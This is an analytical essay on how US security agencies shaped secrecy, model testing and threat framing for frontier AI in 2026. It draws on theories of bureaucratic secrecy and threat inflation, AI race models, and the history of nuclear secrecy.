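# How national security agencies shape secrecy and threat framing in frontier AI development

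## The agencies and their powers over information about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Until recently, the companies decided largely on their own what to publish about a new model and when to release it. During 2026, US intelligence and security agencies took a large part in those decisions. Officials now test some models before release, keep some of the results secret, and sometimes ask a company to hold back a model or drop a line of research.

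Outsiders have trouble judging these decisions because the reasons for them are often as secret as the models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the National Security Agency (NSA) scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials keep it secret. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the models were dangerous, an agency saw a chance to enlarge its role, a politician wanted to look tough on a company, or the company itself preferred a quiet delay to a public one.

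### Security agencies and civilian ones

A security agency is a state body for intelligence, counter-intelligence, code-breaking or the protection of state secrets. The most important one for AI is the NSA, a Defense Department agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects US government systems. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, the military's force for attack and defence on computer networks (The Decoder, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*). President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made the NSA director responsible for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

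The Director of National Intelligence coordinates all US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, took the post in August 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Two months later, Trump also put him in charge of a new federal task force on AI. Intelligence agencies had already sought a bigger role in evaluating models, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Outlook India in *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The director's office also matters for threat framing, meaning the choice of which dangers and rivals to stress and how to describe them. In a June memorandum to the security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the office to prioritise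 collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI.

The Energy Department is a civilian department whose laboratories do a great deal of open science, but three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. For that work, they are effectively security bodies. They matter to AI companies because somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer about bomb design is dangerous, and the people who know the right answer work at restricted sites. Trump's memorandum also lists the Energy Secretary among the officials who are to help companies protect their most advanced systems.

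The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, is clearly civilian. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, describes the centre's work as voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations", in coordination with the intelligence agencies among others. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. VandeHei, by contrast, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and the staff to test top models for dangerous abilities.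 The claim about staff is easier to accept than the claim about skill.

In June 2026 White House officials also told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, NIST's page lists at least one CAISI assessment that came after the White House's instruction. It covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. This is only one case, but CAISI could evidently still publish a report on a Chinese model when reports on American ones had stopped.

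### The NSA's two missions

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American systems. These jobs were easier to keep separate when each country built its own cipher machines. Now a foreign ministry and an American hospital may run the same operating system, and the NSA can use a flaw in it for either job. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer fixes the flaw, which makes the hospital safer but closes a way into the ministry. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can go on reading the ministry's mail, but the hospital stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

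The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built a tool to exploit it. Someone stole and leaked the tool, and in May 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in British hospitals. An interagency panel decides whether to disclose such flaws. The White House has published the panel's general rules, but the individual decisions stay secret.

AI makes the conflict larger because a strong model can find large numbers of flaws. NSA staff are already using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it spots weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The New York Times reported this from current and former officials, and Defense One repeated it in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. An agency in that position has reason to want early access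 to a powerful model, to prefer that rivals' access be delayed, and to say little about what the model found.

Having a conflict of interest does not mean an agency will act on it. In December 2026 the NSA publicly urged companies to upgrade their encryption, which according to VandeHei was sooner than even the AI companies had expected. Better encryption protects foreign targets as well as American ones, so in this case the agency was promoting a defence that could make its own eavesdropping harder.

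### Six means of control

Officials can shape what people know about AI in at least six ways, some based on law and others on informal contact such as a phone call.

Classification is a legal marking that restricts information to people with official clearance and a need to know it. Under the ordinary rules, set out in a 2009 executive order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot classify a model that a company built with its own money. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act covers it regardless of who develops it. Officials can classify their own assessment of a company's model, and the June order provides for this. Developers learn the results "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who complained on X that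 the NSA makes its decision through a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

A clearance is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. The holder undergoes a background investigation, signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and risks prosecution for breaking it. An AI researcher who accepts one gains access to more information but is less free to discuss it. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's agreements with five large developers allow testing in classified settings. An engineer without a clearance may then be unable to see how the company's own model performed. In the memorandum, Trump also offered willing companies government help with "personnel vetting", which would give the agencies some influence over whom a private laboratory trusts.

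The memorandum directs agencies to secure contract terms that require the government's knowledge and approval before a supplier switches off, degrades or materially alters an AI system that the military or the intelligence services depend on. Non-disclosure terms restrict information more directly, and they often protect the company. Under the June order, they cover a developer's intellectual property and the models it hands over early. There is an earlier example from NIST, which is not a security agency. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) observes that the agreements under which NIST tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

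Export controls are the bluntest of the six powers. They restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the law can treat showing it to a foreign citizen in California as an export. This allowed the Commerce Department to order Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The order was by far the most forceful of the year, and it came from a civilian department.

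Early access lets officials use a model before the public does. Under the June order, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda. Defense One cautioned that "access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines, or having it for security tests. An agency can learn much more from some of these arrangements than from others. Any of them gives officials knowledge that outsiders lack and a chance to object, if it comes before release.

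The government can also make informal requests, which have no legal force. In the clearest example, the administration asked AI companies in 2026 to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied.

The review scheme is voluntary on paper, since Trump's order rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But as Koopman pointed out, a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the NSA's designation. The export directive also arrived ten days after the order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the government can command what companies now offer freely, and adds that a company already in dispute with the Pentagon has little leverage to refuse. It also describes an incentive to cooperate, since a reputation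 as a trusted partner of the US government may be worth a good deal of money. Companies still have a choice, and industry sources told Semafor for *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that some firms that had no briefing on the scheme might stay out of it.

### What is being kept secret

Arguments about secrecy in AI go wrong when people defend one kind of secret with reasons that belong to another.

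Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief who gets them avoids the enormous cost of training, and fixing the security flaw afterwards does not recover the copy. The case for keeping weights secret is strong, and the companies mostly agree with it, since the weights of a closed model are their main commercial asset. Methods are a little different, because outside scientists lose something when a laboratory stops publishing them, and rivals may work them out anyway.

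Whether test results and dangerous findings should be kept secret depends largely on timing and detail. Disclosing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers, but users need to hear of it eventually, and the public can learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to misuse it. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the NSA's director. An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Finding a vulnerability is very different from exploiting it, and outsiders cannot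 tell which account is closer to the truth. Senator Ted Budd accepts that the NSA should have a role, but in *CAISI Letter* (2026) he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe models.

The third matter is the government's own rules on how the review works, who takes part, and how officials choose the partners who get a model early. By August the White House had finished its framework for reviewing models. It acknowledged that the text was unclassified but declined to publish it, according to Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeking its release, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Companies saw the framework at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

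Officials defended this by citing national security and the fact that the document was still changing. *View*, a Semafor column, suggested that there was not much to hide yet, and that a government would want to keep a head start on new cyber capabilities private anyway. That last argument supports hiding the test results, but it is a much weaker reason to hide who may apply to be a trusted partner. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, made about the right distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He allowed that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

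### Four explanations, and the trouble with testing them

Officials may keep information secret in response to real threats. If so, secrecy should depend on how much harm disclosure would do. It should be tight for model weights and unrepaired flaws and looser for procedure, and where the danger is temporary, it should end when the danger does.

A less flattering explanation is that agencies act in their institutional interest, seeking budget, authority, access, autonomy and protection from blame. If so, they would also keep merely awkward information secret, and they would tend to issue warnings that support a larger role for themselves.

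Political leaders may be making the decisions, with the agencies carrying out orders that sometimes work against their own interests. For example, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute between Anthropic and the administration. That would be surprising if the NSA were making the decisions for its own benefit.

AI companies' interests may also contribute to secrecy, because it protects their trade secrets, spares them embarrassing test results and can keep information from smaller competitors. Yet OpenAI argued to administration officials for preserving CAISI's power when CAISI was the tester that published its findings, though a company might have its own reasons for wanting a friendly civilian tester.

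These explanations can all be partly true of a single decision. The halt to CAISI's reports could reflect worry about helping hackers. According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw it as an attempt by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain more say over testing. Those sources were parties to the dispute, and the evidence usually has this limitation, because outsiders rely on official texts, court filings and leaks from people with their own motives. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI was removed from the web. Reuters reported the removal in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* but could find no explanation. A month later the Journal's unnamed sources said that the White House had ordered the removal while it completed the executive order,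 but their account did little to explain why.

Secrecy also makes good faith hard to prove. An official with a sound reason for silence often cannot explain it without revealing the secret, so a refusal to explain is weak evidence of either a good or a bad motive. The documents that could settle such questions tend to become public decades later, so the fullest record of how agencies behave in this position concerns atomic bombs and ciphers.

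## Theories of why security agencies favour secrecy and how they judge threats

Scholars have argued about official secrecy for a century, and their theories suggest what to look for in those old files and in the disputes of 2026. Most of them wrote about ministries, armies and police forces, but their reasoning applies fairly easily to AI because it concerns what officials gain from knowing things others don't, and what happens to them if they misjudge a danger.

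### Secrets as a source of power

The German sociologist Max Weber developed the oldest of these theories before 1920, in a text reprinted in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*. He argued that a king, a president or a parliament is an amateur compared with trained officials, and depends on them to explain what is going on. Officials can increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber thought that every bureaucracy does this, and that officials defend the "office secret" far more fiercely than their work requires. They resist parliamentary inquiries most of all, because a bureaucracy "naturally prefers a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament".

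Weber made a large exception for states facing hostile powers and firms facing competitors, where some secrecy follows from the nature of the work. Diplomats can't negotiate entirely in public, and armies have to hide their most important measures. He added that a fighting posture towards outsiders strengthens whoever is in charge at home. The NSA is an awkward case for his theory because nearly everything it does falls within the exception, and the foreign threats that justify its secrecy also add to its power.

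Weber thought that only private businesses know their field better than officials do, because a firm that gets its facts wrong can go bankrupt. He also thought that secrets are safer in a company's books than in a ministry's files. Both points fit frontier AI rather well, since the companies built the models and know much more about them than even the NSA does. If Weber is right, agencies should want early access to models and trusted people inside the laboratories, perhaps more than they want money.

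If all bureaucracies hoard knowledge, as the theory holds, that tendency can't explain why one publishes more than another, or why the same agency is more open in some years than in others. Weber declined to say whether the power of bureaucracy was growing in general, and thought each case had to be examined separately.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who had trained as a social scientist, took up Weber's idea when he chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, he described secrecy as a form of regulation that controls what people may know rather than what they may do. The government has to publish ordinary regulations, and Americans can comment on a proposed rule and challenge it in court, but nobody can contest the withholding of a document without knowing that it exists. Apart from nuclear matters, the secrecy system ran on presidential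 orders, and hardly any statute governed it.

Moynihan also described a trade in secrets, in which an organisation will usually give one up only in exchange for something, such as another secret or a place at a meeting. His main example was VENONA, the US Army project that decoded Soviet spies' messages in the 1940s. The Army passed the results to the FBI, which kept most of them in its director's vault. The CIA learned of the project only in 1952, and President Truman may never have heard of it. The Soviets had known about it since 1948 from an American cipher clerk. Officials could also ignore information that was not classified. In 1960 a public opinion survey found that most Cubans supported Fidel Castro, and its publishers sent it to US agencies a year before the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention to the survey if it had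 been secret.

The comparison with regulation helps to explain why secrecy grows unchecked, but it is less useful for explaining who benefits. Moynihan's case for reform also relied on a forecast that soon looked wrong. Four years before the attacks of September 2001, he wrote that major conflict was no longer a prospect. To his credit, he also quoted the official historians of VENONA, who thought that continued secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War.

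### The official with the stamp

Overclassification means classifying information when its release would not do enough harm to justify the secrecy. Officials can do this without wanting more power, and the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* describes people stamping documents mostly out of habit. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." One intelligence agency had classified a memo about its family day because the person who signed it worked under cover, even though leaving out the name would have solved the problem.

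About 94% of classification actions at that time were "derivative", meaning someone had reused secret material or followed a written guide. About three million officials and contractors could classify material this way. Most had little training, and many did not have to put their names to the decision.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. A government researcher wants to publish a paper on how AI models find software flaws. There is a 1% chance that an attacker will use it to do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit. The paper would also help defenders repair their systems, which is worth 3 units, so publishing it would benefit the public by 2 units on average.

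The official who has to approve the paper faces different incentives. If the paper leads to an attack, the official's career suffers a loss of 50 units, which at a 1% chance is an expected loss of half a unit. If the official classifies the paper, nobody will find out which repairs the defenders failed to make, and there is no penalty. The official therefore classifies it. Making the attack a hundred times less likely would not change the decision, because even a tiny expected loss is larger than zero. A modest penalty for needless secrecy, anything above half a unit, would change it. In the same spirit, the Moynihan Commission recommended that classifiers identify themselves, justify original decisions in detail and have their handling of secrets count in their performance reviews.

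In practice, secrecy makes officials' work harder. They have to lock secret papers away, and they can't easily show them to people outside government whose help they need, such as the software companies that repair flaws. This is probably why officials don't classify everything, and it suggests that agencies would be more open when they depend on outsiders to act.

### How much is overclassified?

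Nobody knows how much classified information is needlessly secret, and the published estimates are less reliable than they look. When the Moynihan Commission collected estimates in the 1990s, the office that oversees classification put the share of needlessly secret documents at between 1% and 10%. The staff of two House subcommittees had proposed rules under which about 90% of existing secrets would no longer qualify, and a former executive secretary of the National Security Council thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. The Pentagon's inspector general found the department's system fundamentally sound. These people were probably measuring different things, since a document can be classified according to the rules and still contain nothing important to protect.

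Counting secrets doesn't help much either. The commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* gives an estimate of 3.6 million classification actions in 1995. Nearly 400,000 were at the Top Secret level, which is meant for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Moynihan reasonably doubted that the government had created that many Top Secret-level secrets in a year. But agencies had extrapolated the totals from samples, and a single action could cover a one-page memo or several hundred pages.

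The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that original classification decisions, which create new secrets, fell from 351,150 in 2004 to 46,800 in 2014, but the cost of protecting secrets rose sharply in 2014. Original decisions made up about 6% of all classification in the 1990s, so a fall in them is weak evidence about the total. Another cited figure, 75%, appears in hearing testimony on Unredacted, a blog about government secrecy, and is based on a quotation from a July 2004 news story.

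Recent evidence from official overseers isn't much firmer. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) calls overclassification a longstanding systemic problem. The office's inspectors visited five agencies that year, read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% figure is not an overclassification rate. The inspectors also found faults in eight of the nine classification guides they examined. At one agency, four people had the authority to classify new information, and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

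The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) again lists overclassification as a priority but does not estimate its extent. The board, which advises the president and Congress, is still asking for the release of interviews and an intelligence summary that the 9/11 Commission compiled more than two decades ago and wanted released.

There is good evidence that US officials classify too much, much of it from people who worked inside the system, but poor evidence of how much too much, and even less evidence of why. Some needless secrecy seems to come from habit, such as classifying a family-day memo, which protects no agency's budget. Hiding embarrassing information more clearly serves an institution's interests. Moynihan quoted Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of pages on missing American soldiers and thought that at most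 a couple of hundred still needed to be secret. Kerry said officials had often classified the rest to hide politically embarrassing information.

### Agencies as rivals

Weber wrote about "the bureaucracy" as though it had one set of interests. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, distinguished between the organisations and officials within it in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways. The first treats a government as a single person who chooses the best means to an end. The second looks at organisations that follow their standard procedures whether or not these suit the occasion. In the third, officials with different jobs bargain with one another, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

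Morton Halperin, who had worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, developed the bargaining account in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that career officials come to identify the nation's security with the health of their own organisation. Each organisation has what Halperin called an "essence", its dominant members' view of its real job. Officials fight for tasks that belong to the essence, neglect the others, and often prefer independence to a larger budget. They also influence which facts and options reach the president, and they leak information when they are losing.

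Halperin's theory gives a more specific prediction for AI than the general idea that agencies like power. It predicts that NSA officials, whose central job is collecting foreign signals, will fight hard for early access to models that can hack and for control over what those models find. It also predicts that they will care much less about testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the NSA also competed for that work, the theory would look incomplete.

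Critics have found two serious problems. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents appoint the heads of agencies, decide whose advice to hear and can overrule them, so blaming the bureaucracy may excuse the politicians who are responsible. The second problem is that officials' jobs don't reliably predict their opinions. Early in the missile crisis, for example, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that the Soviet missiles in Cuba changed the military balance much, and he soon favoured a blockade over an air strike.

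### Who decides what counts as a threat

Theories of secrecy do not explain why some dangers get so much attention. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, offers an explanation based on securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures and a narrower circle of decision-makers. A speaker declares that something valuable, such as a nation, may not survive unless the government acts at once. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience accepts this claim and lets the government break the usual rules. It is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and the danger resembles one that people already fear, as when a general compares AI to the atomic bomb.

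Buzan and his two colleagues deliberately set aside whether the threat is real. Their theory can describe how a warning about Chinese AI wins support, but it cannot establish whether the warning is true. The theory also requires an audience to accept the measures, and when the measures are secret, it is unclear who has accepted them. Buzan and colleagues replied that in some fields, officials established the need for secrecy so long ago that nobody has to argue for it again, as with American weapons programmes that don't appear in the published budget. This is plausible, but if nobody has to make the argument or accept it, an outsider has very little to observe.

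Didier Bigo, a French political scientist who studied European policing and border control, thought dramatic speeches mattered less than office routine in defining threats. In "Security and Immigration" (2002), he described police officers, soldiers, intelligence analysts and private security firms as professionals competing for missions and money. They compile watch lists, statistics and risk profiles, and each group tends to notice the dangers its own tools can find. They also claim to know things they can't reveal, which makes outsiders easy to dismiss.

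Bigo's account seems to fit the US executive order of June 2026, under which the NSA director, an expert in breaking into networks, singles out models by their hacking ability. However, hacking was also the danger for which the most evidence had emerged in 2026, so a disinterested official might have written the same rule. The same difficulty arises wherever the theory is applied, because accurate warnings help the professionals' careers as much as false ones do, and both seem to confirm the theory.

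To separate true warnings from false ones, one needs a standard for threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, proposed four signs, any of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on a whole range of questions that have little to do with one another
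- a lower standard of evidence for alarming reports than for reassuring ones
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons

Kaufmann found all four in the US government's case for invading Iraq in 2003, and he blamed political leaders. In October 2002 the White House published part of an intelligence estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003. Most experts had agreed that the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, but the administration divided them by shifting the debate to whether Saddam might attack Americans directly. Debates about AI policy can shift in a similar way, from what companies owe the public to whether regulation would help China.

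The article rests on one case, as Kaufmann admitted, and it assigns the agencies too little blame. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that analysts had overstated much of the evidence. In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Jane Cramer disputed another part of the account, arguing that neither the president's powers nor public fear explains why opponents of the war lost the argument. She pointed to a norm that makes opposition on military matters look unpatriotic. Cramer and Trevor Thrall later edited a book that compares explanations from international rivalry, domestic politics, psychology and shared ideas. Scholars still disagree about which of these contributed most to the exaggeration's success.

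*Alarums and Excursions*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, gives an economic explanation. A few groups gain a lot from defence policies and organise to promote them, while everyone else bears a small share of the cost. Agencies and companies may be among the groups that gain. An AI developer may sincerely fear a Chinese competitor and also stand to profit if the government shares that fear.

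### When caution is rational

The agencies may still be right, since rivals do spy. Moynihan noted that the first Soviet atomic bomb was almost an exact copy of the American one. An official who fails to foresee the theft of a frontier model's weights may be unable to correct the mistake, whereas a false alarm usually wastes money and time.

The effect of this kind of caution on estimates can be calculated. Suppose that understating a threat is nine times as bad for an official as overstating it by the same amount. Raising the estimate slightly then helps the official nine times as much if the true threat is above the estimate as it hurts if the true threat is below. The official therefore does best to raise the estimate until the true threat is nine times as likely to lie below it as above it, which is the 90th percentile of the official's beliefs about the threat.

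Suppose an analyst thinks a rival's lag in AI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 months. A shorter lag is a greater threat, so the 90th percentile of threat is a lag of 1 month. The analyst reports 1 month instead of the median of 5, without inventing evidence or changing any belief. The analyst's average loss from this report is 4.5 units, compared with 12.5 for reporting the median.

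Whether the report is good depends on who would bear the harm from a wrong estimate. If a missed threat would hurt the country nine times as much as a false alarm, preparing for a 1-month lag is sensible. If both errors would hurt the country about equally and only the analyst's career would suffer more from a missed threat, the report misleads everyone who relies on it. Even in the first case, it can mislead a minister who takes 1 month as the middle estimate and subtracts a little more for safety. The simple remedy is for the analyst to report the median and the range, and let the decision-maker choose how much caution to add.

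This example also casts doubt on Kaufmann's second sign, because a cautious analyst will lean towards the worst case on every question, related or not, without trying to sell a policy. Past errors are also hard to attribute to one motive. The "missile gap", a Soviet lead in rockets that many Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist, could have come from prudence, self-interest or politics. It's more informative to check whether officials disclosed their full range of estimates, and whether they were equally cautious about dangers that brought their agency no money or authority.

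Fear of blame can also discredit sound warnings. Moynihan used the phrase "Pearl Harbor Syndrome" for the attitude of J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, who wanted to ensure that nobody could ever accuse the bureau of failing to warn the president. In May 1946 Hoover told a friend of Truman's about an enormous Soviet spy ring in Washington and listed some fourteen names. Suspicions about two of them, Alger Hiss and Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, were well founded. But the first name was Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, whose inclusion was absurd to anyone who knew him. Moynihan thought this discredited the accusations that were true. False alarms therefore do more harm than the simple 9-to-1 calculation allows, since each one makes the next warning easier to ignore.

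### How secrecy and exaggeration affect a race

An exaggerated view of a rival may also change what AI developers do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its assumptions. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

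A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 minus their "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount called the gap. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − gap to win. Winning that way is worth about *s* − gap to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The follower will therefore hold back as long as *s* is no more than the gap divided by enmity, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without the follower undercutting it. With enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. As the gap shrinks towards zero, disaster becomes almost certain.

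Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can be more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams give up more safety, and the average chance of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, that chance rises to 42%, because teams that discover they are nearly level take huge risks.

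The effect of learning a rival's capability depends on the values assumed in the model, though. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56% when teams know only their own capability to 42% when they also know their rival's. This is because the leading team is more likely to find that it is far enough ahead to be careful.

In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, adds luck and varies how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In their model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves that chance a lot. When capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn that they are close compete harder, while those who learn that they are far apart ease off.

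One limited argument for secrecy is that two developers that are nearly level might both be safer if neither knew it. But this is only a reason to hide capabilities, not safety methods, test procedures or the rules for choosing trusted partners. It also depends on the developers staying calm when they don't know where their rival stands. In practice, when a government hides what it knows about a rival, people guess or rely on whatever estimate the agencies choose to release.

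In this model, exaggerating a rival's progress can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose each month of lead is worth 0.1 of capability and enmity is 1. A leader who is 5 months ahead can keep safety at 0.5 and still win. If the leader believes the cautious analyst's report of a 1-month lead, it cuts safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. The estimate was prudent for the analyst, but it makes everyone less safe, including the analyst.

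Other theorists disagree about how much such information matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner's advantage is so large that rivals compete however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. More accurate estimates might do little to slow such rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the premise that a country does best to race whatever its opponent does, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a government that exaggerates a rival's effort can help bring about the effort it warned of. All these arguments rest on assumptions, and the assumption that safety always slows development is doubtful, because a more reliable model may well be more useful too.

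### What each explanation predicts

Several of the four explanations can fit the same decision, so the useful cases for telling them apart are those where the public danger, the agency's interest, the president's wishes and the companies' profits would lead to different decisions.

| Explanation | Secrecy one should observe | Threat estimates one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
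| Response to real threats | Officials guard what would help an attacker, publish the rules, and release findings once the danger has passed. | Analysts give a median and a range, and revise them in both directions. | Officials hide harmless or already public facts, or keep old secrets without a current reason. |
| Agencies' own interests | Agencies hide their mistakes, resist outside testers, and trade secrets for access. | Warnings favour dangers that the agency has the tools to handle, and become louder before decisions on budgets and powers. | An agency gives up access or authority without pressure, or promotes a defence that hampers its own work. |
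| Direction by political leaders | Secrecy changes with the president's agenda, sometimes against an agency's advice. | Leaders release alarming findings and hold back the caveats, while analysts are more doubtful in private. | Practice stays the same under presidents with different aims, or agencies ignore orders. |
| AI companies' interests | Secrecy protects trade secrets and embarrassing test results, often at a company's request. | Official warnings about rivals match what companies lobby for, such as limits on foreign competitors. | Leading companies lose heavily from the secrecy and lobby against it. |

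## Historical records of nuclear and cryptographic secrecy

Officials who dealt with atomic bombs and ciphers often wrote down why they wanted something kept secret, in memos they did not expect outsiders to read. Historians, congressional committees and a presidential inquiry later obtained many of them. These memos are better evidence of motive than anything yet available on frontier AI. However, they are only a selection, and the NSA has released just part of its history.

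### Physicists who censored themselves

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938, and physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might make an enormously powerful bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, asked his colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on the subject. A group in Paris refused, and most physicists disliked the idea. In April 1940 American scientists agreed among themselves to withhold papers that might help Germany (House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980), although no security agency had told them to.

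The best evidence for physicists withholding their results is a measurement that Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish in 1940. It showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from less pure graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing Fermi's measurement might not have changed this, because some German scientists already suspected that impurities had caused their result.

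The lack of published fission research was itself a clue to the American bomb effort. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched American and British journals for reactions to his own work on uranium. He found nothing on fission, and the leading researchers in the field had stopped appearing in the journals. He guessed that the Americans had made the research secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. Igor Kurchatov took charge of a Soviet bomb project that October. Flyorov's letter was not the only cause, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since 1941.

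### Compartments and spies

The US Army took over the work in 1942 through the Manhattan Project. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what their jobs required. About twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, even a chemist working with the metal had to call it "Tuballoy" or risk prison, as William Wilcox recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

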